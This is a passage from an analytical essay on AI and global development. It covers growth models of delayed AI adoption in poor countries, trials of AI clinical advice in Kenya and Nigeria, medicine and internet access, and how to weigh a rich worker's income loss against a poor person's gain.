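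In 2021 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned that AI could close this route. Their summary, *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that labour-saving technology may undo developing countries' gains from globalization. For example, an American retailer orders shirts from Dhaka because sewing costs less there. If a machine in Ohio could sew as cheaply, the retailer would save on shipping and get its shirts sooner, and Bangladesh would lose the order. Countries that had not yet built garment factories would lose the chance to start. The profits would go to whoever owned the machines, and a few firms in rich countries might own most of them.

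This has not happened to shirt-making. Sewing has been hard to automate for decades because cloth stretches and slips, and AI is still much better at office work than at handling things. But several African governments had already turned away from factories and toward the exports that AI threatens first. AI Frontiers describes how countries in sub-Saharan Africa have hoped that financial technology, outsourcing and IT would take them directly from farming to knowledge work.

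How much poor countries stand to lose depends on how well growth through exported services would have worked without AI. In *Six takes on AI and global development*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks this path is "dead", but also that people overrated it because of India and the Philippines. Other countries might not have been able to copy their success. Tadepalli, a former development economist, describes these opinions as worth very little, but figures for Kenya give them some support. Finance, IT and professional services produced 19 percent of the country's growth between 2006 and 2019 with only 2 percent of its jobs. Losing these industries would badly hurt Kenya's economy, but they would not have employed most Kenyans even without AI.

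Poor countries were short of jobs before AI. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, reports that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade, and that only about 420 million can expect to find a job. The shortfall of roughly 800 million doesn't include any effect of AI. People who would have lacked a proper job even without AI have not lost one to it, even if AI makes it harder for their governments to address the shortage.

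AI also creates some exports for developing countries. The World Trade Organization expects AI to raise world trade by more than a third by 2040, partly by cutting the cost of translation and customs clearance. Developing countries supply at least a third of the world's trade in the goods that go into AI systems, such as chips, electronics and data-centre equipment, but most of that supply comes from China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. None of them is a low-income country, so these exports do little to help the farmer's children.

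### Ten years behind

Delay is a greater threat to the farmer than automation. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the large American grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tries to estimate how much harm delay could do. Rafael Proenca, who works on economic growth in poor countries at Coefficient Giving, built the model.

The model treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing a tax return. Machines do a share *f* of the tasks and people do the rest. With *K* for the stock of machines and *L* for the number of workers, output is

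*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*L*/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

If machines do 30 percent of tasks (*f* = 0.3), doubling the number of machines raises output by 23 percent, because a limited number of workers must still do the other 70 percent. If machines do 90 percent of tasks, doubling them raises output by 87 percent. An economy can use its output to build more machines but not to make more workers, so growth speeds up as machines take over more tasks.

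Proenca assumes that AI raises *f* in the leading economies slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain. In the central scenario, this takes 15 years and ends with machines doing every task, at which point the economy grows by 18 percent a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

One reason for the lag is that automation pays only where labour is expensive. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, an employer in Seattle saves $15,000 by replacing a worker who costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the same worker costs $2,000, the employer would lose $48,000. If the cost of robots halves every three years, it takes about fifteen years to fall from the Seattle wage to the Lilongwe one. Higher interest rates and less reliable electricity also slow automation in poor countries, and more of their output comes from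 farming and mining, which AI will probably automate later than banking or law.

When one country lags another by a fixed number of years, the income gap between them is much larger if growth is fast. If two countries each grow by 2 percent a year and one is ten years behind, the leading country's income is 1.22 times the other's. At 18 percent growth, the same lag makes it 5.2 times as large. The table gives the ratio for other growth rates and lags.

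| Growth per year | 5 years behind | 10 years behind | 15 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| 5 percent | 1.28 | 1.63 | 2.08 |
| 15 percent | 2.01 | 4.05 | 8.14 |
| 18 percent | 2.29 | 5.23 | 11.97 |

Proenca applies this to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been if AI had reached them at the same time as the rich. Discounted at 4 percent a year, the shortfall adds up to $1.2 quadrillion, or about eleven times the world's current annual output. Coefficient Giving converts this shortfall into an equivalent number of lives saved, using a formula for the welfare value of extra income.

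The shortfall is about $222,000 per person, for billions of people. That is close to the $234,000 that the accountant could expect to lose if her firm dismissed her in a slump. But the shortfall is measured against poor countries adopting AI at the same time as rich ones, which no policy could achieve. Shortening the lag by one year is more realistic, and in the model it is worth $42.6 trillion, or roughly $7,900 per person.

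### What the model needs to be true

These results depend on Proenca's assumption that machines will be able to do nearly all physical work, from cooking to construction, almost as well as people. Proenca concedes that the argument matters much less if they can't. If AI automates only office work, growth in rich countries levels off early, and poor countries can specialise in physical work for export. A follow-up essay, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (Proenca, 2026), assumes these robots will exist and is more pessimistic about trade, concluding that poor countries will probably no longer be able to grow through labour-intensive exports.

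A growth rate of 18 percent is also far above what most economists expect. It is slightly higher than the 15 percent that Korinek and colleagues give for the United States in their "extreme" scenario. Coefficient Giving mentions a much lower forecast of about 5 percent a year in 2050, from AI experts who were asked to assume rapid progress. At that rate, a ten-year lag produces a 1.63-fold difference in incomes.

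An International Monetary Fund (IMF) scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, reported by Coefficient Giving, has a still lower figure. Even with high adoption, AI adds about 4 percent to the region's GDP over ten years. If the farmer's household has five members and gets its proportionate share, that is about 60 cents a day for the whole household, somewhat less than the dollar a day assumed earlier for better crop advice. Getting it ten years late would cost the household about $2,200, or $440 per person. A ten-year delay would therefore cost a few hundred dollars per person if robots can't do physical work, and a few hundred thousand if they can. The farmer is much poorer than the average person in Proenca's model, though, and would presumably be nearer the bottom of any range.

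The World Bank's figures fall between these extremes but are closer to the IMF's. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they would catch up less than half as fast. Per person, they would catch up even more slowly because their populations are growing faster.

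Proenca's model also leaves out how a country's income is distributed, which matters a great deal for the farmer. In the formula, workers' share of output is 1 − *f*. When machines do everything, that share is zero, and all income goes to the people who own the machines. A country could be growing by 18 percent a year while a farmer with no machines got nothing, unless his government taxed the owners and paid him. The average shortfall of $222,000 is therefore a poor guide to what delay would cost him, though it is better evidence of what his country could have afforded.

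### How long the lag might be

The ten-year lag is a guess and could be too long or too short. The World Bank says AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Proenca relies on research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who put the internet's lag at about six years. The two internet figures must measure different things. Comin and Mestieri also found that new technologies now arrive sooner, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has grown.

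AI seems to be following that pattern. By April 2025 nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries, where many people also have no internet access. Usage differs 36-fold, while the share of jobs exposed to AI differs only about threefold. The IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026) estimates that AI saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year worldwide. In developing economies nearly all of the value goes to a small group of professionals, whereas in high-income countries it is spread much more widely.

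Widespread use might not be enough either. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) argues that catching up depends less on access to AI than on being able to use new knowledge productively. In a Kenyan trial described by the World Bank, for example, small business owners got an AI adviser through WhatsApp. Those who were already doing well improved their results, but those who had been struggling earned less than before. This was apparently because the struggling owners followed generic advice that didn't suit their business, while the stronger owners kept asking until they got something useful.

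Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) take up the same problem in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*, a November paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Björkegren (2026) had already given one reason for doubt in an essay, *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, which observes that firms in rich countries are adding AI to the jobs of people who already do knowledge work. Knowledge workers make up 41 percent of workers in high-income countries and under 10 percent in low- and middle-income ones. An insurance company in Chicago can give AI to thousands of analysts who know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, while most employers in Malawi have no such employees.

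In rich countries, people worried about jobs want AI that assists workers without replacing them. But in a country with few accountants, AI that did an accountant's whole job might be more useful, because a shopkeeper could use it without hiring anyone. Automating skilled work would probably help the farmer less. Björkegren doubts that even millions of data scientists could do much for small farms, because other problems hold farming back. If that is right, the estimate of a dollar a day from better crop advice is probably too high, and the farmer loses less from the delay than it seemed.

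### When AI does only office work

If AI stays much better at office work than at physical work, standard trade theory gives a more hopeful answer than Proenca's model. The theory, known as Heckscher-Ohlin, explains trade by what each country has in abundance. Rich countries have many educated workers, so they sell software and financial services, while poor countries have many workers with little schooling and sell coffee and clothes. In the simplest version, trade equalises pay for the same type of worker everywhere, so rich countries are richer only because a larger share of their workers are educated and therefore better paid.

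When AI replaces educated workers, the work they do becomes abundant and their pay falls. Physical work becomes relatively scarce and its pay rises, because the new software and services still require people to grow, build and carry things. Rich countries have more educated workers and poor countries have more manual workers, so average wages in the two converge.

But part of the money that used to pay educated workers now goes to the owners of AI. In a hypothetical world of 100 people, 20 live in a rich country and 80 in a poor one. Educated workers earn 3 and the others earn 1. Educated workers make up 40 percent of the rich country and 10 percent of the poor one, so average incomes are 1.8 and 1.2, a ratio of 1.5. After AI is introduced, everyone's wage becomes 1.5. AI also produces rents of 50, and people in the rich country own 80 percent of them. That gives them 2 each on top of their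 wages, while people in the poor country get 0.125 each. Average incomes are now 3.5 and about 1.6, and the ratio has risen to 2.2 even though wages are equal.

To keep the ratio at 1.5, the poor country would have to own about half of the rents. The exact share depends on the invented numbers, but it is bound to be large because the poor country has many more people to share its rents. Real poor countries own far less than half of the world's AI models, chips and data centres, so proposals to share AI rents across borders matter a great deal to this argument. Strong competition between AI companies would also help by pushing down prices until most of the gain went to users.

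The theory leaves out a lot. Rich countries also have better roads, courts and machines, so a bus driver in Oslo earns far more than an equally good one in Nairobi, and AI wouldn't change that by lowering analysts' pay. If AI makes educated workers more productive instead of replacing them, their pay rises and wages diverge. The farmer gains only if he sells something that people in richer places want more of, which might be true of coffee but not of the maize his family eats.

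Still, the theory implies that the accountant's and the farmer's interests conflict. The same fall in the price of office work that ends the accountant's career raises the value of physical work in the farmer's country. Whether the farmer gains much again depends on robots. If they can soon do physical work cheaply, the advantage disappears within a few years, and Proenca's model becomes the better guide.

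### Loss, delay and a wider gap

A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to software that answers the phones has suffered the same kind of loss as the accountant. Few people are in her position yet, but each may lose a larger share of her income than the accountant would. Her younger cousin, who had hoped to work in the same building, is harder to classify. If the industry would have kept growing without AI, then AI has made her worse off. If Tadepalli is right that the industry was never going to employ many people in most countries, then someone like her in Kenya or Ghana has mostly lost the hope of a job she was unlikely to get.

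The farmer gets the benefits of AI later than people in the leading economies do. In Proenca's model, his country ends up far richer than it would have been without AI. After 25 years it is growing by 18 percent a year, the same rate as the leading economies ten years earlier. His family still goes without during those ten years. If poor countries never fully adopt AI, as happened with many earlier technologies, the delay becomes permanent. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

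Some people think a wider gap between rich and poor countries is bad in itself, but it should be counted separately from lost wages or late medicine because it can grow without making anyone in the poor country worse off. In the example of 100 people, the ratio of average incomes goes from 1.5 to 2.2 while the poor country's average rises from 1.2 to 1.6. Poor countries also get richer very quickly in Proenca's model, though its headline result, a fivefold gap between rich and poor countries, is easy to misread as poor countries getting poorer.

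A gap can turn into a loss, however, if rich countries bid up the price of things poor people need. Proenca expects investors to move money to the countries where AI earns the most, which would raise interest rates in poor countries relative to rich ones. If a farmer in Malawi has to pay more to borrow for seed because lenders can earn more from data centres in Virginia, AI has made him poorer than he was. The World Bank warns that data centres could also push up the price of energy. Nobody has yet measured how much either effect costs a village like his.

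## How much would AI add to the medicine and internet access of the poor?

Besides a higher income, the farmer's family might hope for better medical care and a useful internet connection from AI. Either could matter more to them than the few hundred dollars per person that a ten-year delay would cost under modest growth forecasts. A child can die, for example, for lack of a cheap drug.

AI could improve medicine for the poor by helping researchers find new drugs, health workers diagnose and treat patients, or clinics get existing medicines to the people who need them. Delivery doesn't depend on AI, since governments and charities have delivered cheap medicines without it for decades, but many people die where those efforts fail. Malaria killed roughly 600,000 people in 2024 by the World Health Organization's estimate, most of them young children in Africa, though a course of treatment costs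 only a dollar or two. Tuberculosis is also curable, and the World Bank notes that it still kills more than a million people a year.

### New drugs

Chemists use AI to choose a protein to target and to design molecules that might bind to it. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of such molecules passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the historical average. In the second phase, which starts to test whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, much the same as for other drugs. The sample was small, and AI has improved a great deal since. But however quickly chemists find a molecule, a trial still has to follow patients for months or years.

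Companies also tend to work on diseases whose patients can pay. One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs in 2025, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, treats a lung-scarring disease that mostly affects people over 60, so the accountant is more likely to need it than the farmer's children. Cheaper drug discovery could still help the children if charities and governments use it to get more new drugs for the same money, especially against malaria and tuberculosis, which are becoming resistant to existing drugs.

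A successful drug then has to reach poor countries. In 1996 combination therapy turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one for people in rich countries. It cost more than $10,000 a year, and few Africans got it until an Indian manufacturer offered a generic version for about $350 a year in 2001 and foreign aid began to pay for treatment a few years later. Millions of people died in the meantime. AI could take years off the search for the next such drug without shortening the time it takes to reach poor countries.

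### AI advice in the clinic

The best evidence on AI advice comes from Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the officer's notes as she types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. She has to read a red warning before continuing.

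*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. At that rate, it prevents a treatment error in about one visit in 14. But when the clinics phoned patients later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

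A randomised trial at the same chain then measured patient outcomes directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool in 2025 and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed, for example because symptoms persisted or the patient died, in 2.2 percent of cases with AI and 2.0 percent without it.

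Those raw figures, which make the tool look slightly harmful, don't account for the two groups of officers seeing patients in different places. At the Kawangware clinic, officers with AI saw 329 patients and officers without it saw 24. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI cut the odds of failure by 23 percent, with a plausible range from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

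The AI cost 4 cents per patient. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs $8, not counting computers, internet and training. Clinicians with the tool also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. So even a small benefit would make it worth having, and the trial was much too small to rule one out. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

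The fall in errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers judged written notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem over 660 visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from an AI model. A physician examined the same patient and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

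The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. University physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the share of illnesses detected. The AI's recommendations on tests and prescriptions moved plans away from the physician's choice about as often as toward it. AI feedback can make notes more complete and consistent, but it can't add symptoms that the health worker never asked about.

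AI may help more than these trials found. Both took place between January and July 2025, and current models are much better. Penda was also unusually well run before it introduced the AI, so the AI had fewer mistakes to correct there than it would in a typical rural clinic. And bad care kills many people. Agweyu and colleagues point out that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. Some of those patients needed a better diagnosis, though others needed a drug, a blood transfusion or a surgeon that the clinic didn't have.

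AI may be most useful where no expert is available. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from community health workers in Rwanda and compared five AI models' answers with those of local clinicians. According to a summary by CHW Central (2026), the AI answers were generally better and far cheaper, though slightly worse in the local language. Better answers do not necessarily make patients healthier.

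The results for scans and heart recordings are more encouraging. MDedge's *Can AI Improve Cardiomyopathy Detection in Pregnant Women?* describes a randomised trial of 1,232 pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria, in which screening with an AI-guided digital stethoscope doubled the detection of a dangerous weakness of the heart. The World Bank reports that AI let clinics in Bangladesh screen nearly 40 percent more people per day for diabetic eye disease. These trials measure screening and detection, but patients benefit only if someone then treats them. World Bank researchers identified nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care, of which only 17 measured effects on patients, care or costs in low-resource settings.

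### Why cheap medicines don't arrive

Even cheap medicine can be expensive for a poor family that pays out of pocket. At market exchange rates, the farmer's $3 a day may be worth little more than a dollar, so a $2 malaria treatment can cost more than everything one member of his household consumes in a day. Governments can subsidise the drug, but then people whose fevers have other causes buy it too, and the money runs out. AI can help direct the subsidy to people who have malaria. In Kenya, drug shops did this with an app that reads malaria tests from a photograph. The World Bank reports that more customers took a test and that the cost of treating each infected person fell.

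Patents raise the price of new drugs by giving one company the sole right to sell them, usually for 20 years from filing. Patents contribute little to deaths from diarrhoea or most pneumonia, because the standard treatments are old and anyone may make them.

Supply is a problem for both old and new drugs. Some clinics in Sierra Leone had too much of a medicine while others had none. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung worked with the government on software that predicts how much each clinic will need and divides the national stock accordingly. Penn Today reports that after a rollout in five districts, consumption of the medicines the software allocated rose by 19 percent. More consumption doesn't prove better health, but this is an impressive result for a cheap tool that required no new drugs. AI can therefore help with delivery, though delivery doesn't depend on it.

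Health workers may not give the right treatment even when they know what it is. Oral rehydration salts cost a few cents and prevent most deaths from childhood diarrhoea, yet many children never get them. For *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (2024), Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues sent actors to more than 2,000 private health-care providers in India to describe a sick two-year-old. Stock shortages explained only about 6 percent of the failure to prescribe the salts, while providers' belief that parents didn't want them explained around 42 percent. When an actor asked for the salts, providers prescribed them much more often. Since most providers already knew about the salts, an AI tool might do more good by telling parents to ask for them than by informing providers.

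### A new drug in a year of aid cuts

Lenacapavir shows how these obstacles combine. This injection, developed by the American company Gilead, protects people from HIV for six months. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected, compared with 16 of 1,068 given daily pills. The United States approved it for prevention in June 2025, and its list price there was $28,218 a year.

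Gilead had already licensed six generic manufacturers to supply the drug to 120 mostly poorer countries. In September 2025, two of the manufacturers, backed by the Gates Foundation and other funders, promised to sell it for about $40 a year from 2027, roughly one seven-hundredth of the American price. Zambia and Eswatini received their first doses in November 2025, five months after the American approval. HIV treatment in the 1990s took years to reach poorer countries after it was approved in America. The licences exclude several middle-income countries, including Brazil, so poor Brazilians could wait longer than Zambians.

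In the trial, about 2.4 of every 100 women would have caught HIV each year without protection. At $40 per woman a year, preventing one infection in such a group would cost about $1,700 in drugs. Someone must also test the women, give the injections and find those who miss an appointment. The US government and the Global Fund, an international financier of health programmes, originally planned to reach two million people in three years, while about 1.3 million people a year were becoming infected.

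Much of the money for that work has gone. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated in *Financing Global Health* (2025) that aid for health fell by 21 percent in 2025, to about $39 billion, mainly because the United States cut its contribution by two-thirds. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) projected in the *Lancet* that ending American aid programmes could cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the link between aid and mortality over the previous two decades was entirely causal and that nobody replaces the lost money. Even a tenth of it would be 1.4 million deaths.

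Health aid fell by about $10 billion in one year. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have announced $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, and the foundation and two partners have committed $60 million to evaluating health AI in poorer countries, according to The Borgen Project. The cut is about ninety times the two sums combined. AI would have to make the remaining aid much more effective just to bring poor patients back to where they were in 2024.

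### Who is offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, estimated in November 2025 that 2.2 billion people were offline, 96 percent of them in low- and middle-income countries. Most of them could get a signal. The World Bank cites a count of 3.4 billion people who don't use mobile internet, 3.1 billion of whom live within range of a network. This total is higher than the ITU's, probably because the ITU counts people as online if they have used the internet on any device, such as a friend's phone or a computer at school.

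New masts would therefore help fewer than one in ten of the people without mobile internet. The rest need an affordable phone, somewhere to charge it, and something useful to do with it in a language they understand. The GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, estimates that a basic internet phone costs the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 99 percent of a month's income. For the farmer's household of five, a $40 phone costs about as much as everything they consume in a week.

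AI may be making this worse. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, reported in December 2025 that parts for phones selling under $200 cost 20 to 30 percent more than at the start of the year, as chipmakers turned to making memory for AI data centres.

Electricity is another obstacle. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have none, and fewer than half of people in low-income countries have access. The World Bank explains that the market doesn't fix this because many governments make power companies sell electricity to rural households below the market price. These governments promise to make up the difference, but then pay late or dispute the bill. The companies lose money on every extra unit they sell in a village, so they ration the supply.

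AI could make the internet useful to people who can't read, though it does nothing directly about prices or power cuts. One service, Ask Viamo Anything, lets people in countries such as Zambia and Pakistan dial a local number on a basic phone, ask a question aloud and hear an answer. They don't need an internet connection, because the AI runs elsewhere and the phone only carries the call.

### What a connection brings

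Getting online can bring large benefits even without AI. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied the undersea cables that reached African coasts in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Only places already linked to a country's land network could use the faster connection, so they compared employment changes there with changes in unlinked places. Fast internet raised the employment rate by about 3 to 13 percent, depending on the dataset, with little sign that the jobs had moved from elsewhere.

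Less-educated workers gained too, but much of the growth was in skilled jobs. Some of those are office jobs that AI can now do, so a town that gets fast internet in 2027 may gain fewer of them than a similar town did in 2010. The research was also done in places near a cable, and the farmer may live far from one.

*The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet* (Bahia, Castells and colleagues, 2024) examines a situation closer to his. It followed Nigerian households as mobile broadband coverage spread. Coverage raised consumption and reduced poverty, mainly in rural areas, and more women found work.

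Mobile money helped the poor without requiring an internet connection, because it lets people send and store money by text message. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, Suri and Jack (2016) studied M-PESA, a Kenyan service launched in 2007. They compared households in areas where the number of M-PESA agents grew quickly with households in areas where it grew slowly. They estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 households, 2 percent of the national total, out of extreme poverty and helped about 185,000 women move from farming into business. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) objected that the study ignored new businesses that failed or took customers from existing ones. The poverty figure may well be too high, but it is easy to see how M-PESA would help, because a family whose harvest fails can get money from a relative in Nairobi within minutes.

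### Small AI and leapfrogging

Many Kenyans never had a bank account or a landline and went straight to mobile money with M-PESA. It is a common example of leapfrogging, in which a poor country skips a stage that rich countries went through. The World Bank hopes for something similar from "small AI", cheap tools that do one job well on the phones and networks people already have. An app called Nuru identifies crop diseases from a photograph of a leaf, works offline, and was more accurate than agricultural advisers. A maths tutor that works by text message gave students in Ghana about a year's extra learning for roughly $5 each. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some farmers as much as $560, which is more than the dollar a day assumed earlier for crop advice would add up to in a year.

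World Bank president Ajay Banga makes the same case with the example of an illiterate woman in India who diagnoses her crops by pointing a basic 3G phone at a leaf (Liu, 2026, *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*). These tools are also becoming cheaper to run. Between 2022 and 2024, the size of the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from 540 billion parameters to 3.8 billion, small enough for a phone.

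Critics reply that AI won't let poor countries leapfrog because it depends on things they lack, which economists call complements. Mobile phones could replace landlines, but AI still needs electricity. Optimists answer that a useful enough technology will attract investment in whatever it needs. The critics point out that electricity has been useful for about 140 years, yet hundreds of millions of Africans still don't have it. The World Bank concedes much of this, saying that countries can skip a technology with one purpose but rarely one used across the whole economy, such as electric power, on which later technologies depend.

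Part of the objection doesn't apply to small AI, because a phone that runs a model offline needs only a small solar panel for power. Other complements, such as laboratory tests, are harder to do without. One app analyses the sound of a person's cough and correctly flags nine in ten people who have tuberculosis. Suppose a health worker uses it on 1,000 villagers, five of whom have the disease, and it also wrongly flags a fifth of the healthy ones. It would flag about 204 people, including four or five of the sick. Each would need a laboratory test, at about $8, to confirm whether they have tuberculosis.

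Testing those 204 people costs about $1,600, or $360 for each case found, while testing the whole village would cost $8,000, or $1,600 per case. The app cuts the cost of finding a case by more than three-quarters. But if the nearest laboratory is closed or has run out of supplies, those 204 people are left worried and without a diagnosis.

The benefit of AI imaging also depends on what clinics already have. In Maharashtra, India, where clinics were already taking chest X-rays, software read them more accurately and more cheaply than radiologists. Lung-health camps in Nigeria had to pay for portable machines as well as software, and adding AI-read X-rays to a symptom check found only eight more cases while raising costs considerably. The World Bank still sees value in such screening because it can find people who have no symptoms yet and may infect others.

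The critics are probably right that AI won't let a country like the farmer's skip electrification or build a modern health service without staff and drugs. But small AI can be useful without doing either. A forecast that helps him choose when to sow is worth having in a village with no grid, and so is software that helps get the right drugs to his clinic. How much his family can gain from AI medicine in the next few years depends heavily on whether that clinic has medicines, electricity and a nurse, all of which governments and donors could pay for now.

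## How do a rich worker's loss and a poor person's gain compare in welfare?

Governments and donors could spend the money that would stock the farmer's clinic on displaced professionals instead. To choose, they need to know how much good a dollar does for people with very different incomes. An extra $500 a year makes little difference to someone on $100,000, but for someone on $1,000 it could mean a second meal every day. Economists call the welfare that one more dollar brings the marginal utility of income. It falls as a person gets richer, which is known as diminishing marginal utility.

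### The formula and an example

The standard formula for the welfare *u* that a person gets from consuming *c* dollars' worth of goods in a year is

*u*(*c*) = ln *c*, when *η* = 1

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − *η*)/(1 − *η*), otherwise

The parameter *η* (eta) sets how fast marginal utility falls. An extra dollar is worth *c*^(−*η*). If one person has twice another's income, a dollar brings the richer person half as much welfare when *η* is 1, and 35 percent as much when *η* is 1.5. If *η* were zero, a dollar would be worth the same to everyone.

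Suppose a professional loses a $100,000-a-year job and ends up earning $70,000, while a poor person's income rises from $1,000 to $1,500 a year. The poor person starts at $2.74 a day, about as poor as the farmer. When *η* = 1, only percentage changes in income matter, and a raise of about 43 percent offsets a 30 percent cut. The professional loses ln(100,000/70,000) = 0.357 and the poor person gains ln(1,500/1,000) = 0.405, so the $500 gain changes welfare slightly more than the $30,000 loss. With *η* = 1.5, the welfare gain is about 9.4 times as large as the loss.

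But the $30,000 needed to make up the professional's lost pay for a year could instead give sixty poor people $500 each. With *η* = 1, the transfers would produce about 68 times as much welfare. They would still do more good if administration and theft took 98 percent of the money.

| *η* | One $500 gain, as a multiple of the $30,000 loss | Sixty $500 gains, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|
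| 0 | 0.017 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 68 |
| 1.25 | 3.3 | 196 |
| 1.5 | 9.4 | 564 |
| 2 | 78 | 4,667 |

Whether one professional's loss outweighs one poor person's gain depends heavily on *η*, and the answer reverses at about 0.97. The choice of how to spend $30,000 hardly depends on *η*, because spending it on the sixty people adds more welfare at any value above zero.

### How fast the value of money falls

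In the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) collect estimates of *η* from several kinds of evidence. The most direct comes from surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Researchers use the answers to measure how quickly the effect of extra income fades as incomes rise. For Britain, this gives an *η* of about 1.3, with a margin of error that includes 1.

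Another method infers *η* from income tax. If a country taxes people so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare, its tax schedule reveals its politicians' implicit *η*, which equals ln(1 − marginal rate)/ln(1 − average rate). For example, if someone pays 30 percent of her income in tax and 42 percent of her last pound, *η* is about 1.5, which is also what British tax schedules imply. Politicians also set taxes to raise revenue and win elections, however. The figure from insurance is higher, at 2.2, because people pay a lot to avoid large losses, but it measures fear of risk, which is different from concern for the poor.

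Pooling the British estimates gives 1.53. Surveys of experts give lower figures, and philosophers' answers to a set of choices have a median of 1.25. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25, which makes the poor person's $500 gain a little over three times as large in welfare terms as the professional's loss.

Nearly all of this evidence compares people within rich countries, but the incomes in the example are a hundredfold apart. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, warns that researchers know little about marginal utility outside a range of roughly $14,000 to $140,000 a year. Estimating it at $1,000 therefore requires a long extrapolation. Estimates based on how much rich countries give in foreign aid can be below 1, but they may show only that donors care less about foreigners.

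High values also have odd implications. With *η* = 2, raising someone from $1,000 to $1,500 does a third as much good as giving her unlimited wealth. With *η* = 1.5, it does 18 percent as much. Some people will find even the second figure hard to believe, which is a reason to put little trust in the bottom rows of the table. A value between 1 and 1.5 seems most reasonable. In that range, the poor person's gain is larger than the professional's loss, though perhaps only slightly.

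### What income leaves out

The formula ignores the harm that unemployment does to life satisfaction beyond the lost income. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes measuring every outcome by its effect on how people rate their own lives. The unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* defines as one point on a ten-point life satisfaction scale for one person for one year.

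Converting unemployment and income into this unit requires estimates of how much each changes life satisfaction. *The Origins of Happiness* (Clark, Flèche and colleagues, 2018) estimates that doubling a person's income adds a little under 0.2 points out of 10, while unemployment subtracts about 0.7. By these estimates, a year of unemployment lowers life satisfaction as much as halving someone's income more than three times over.

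If doubling a person's income adds 0.2 points of life satisfaction, the professional loses about 0.10 points a year from her 30 percent pay cut, and the poor person's $500 is worth about 0.12 points with *η* = 1. Her loss would be the larger one if she lost just another 0.014 points. The table gives the extra year-long loss of life satisfaction that would reverse each result.

| | *η* = 1 | *η* = 1.5 |
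|---|---|---|
| One poor person gains $500 | 0.014 points | 0.86 points |
| Sixty poor people gain $500 each | 6.9 points | 58 points |

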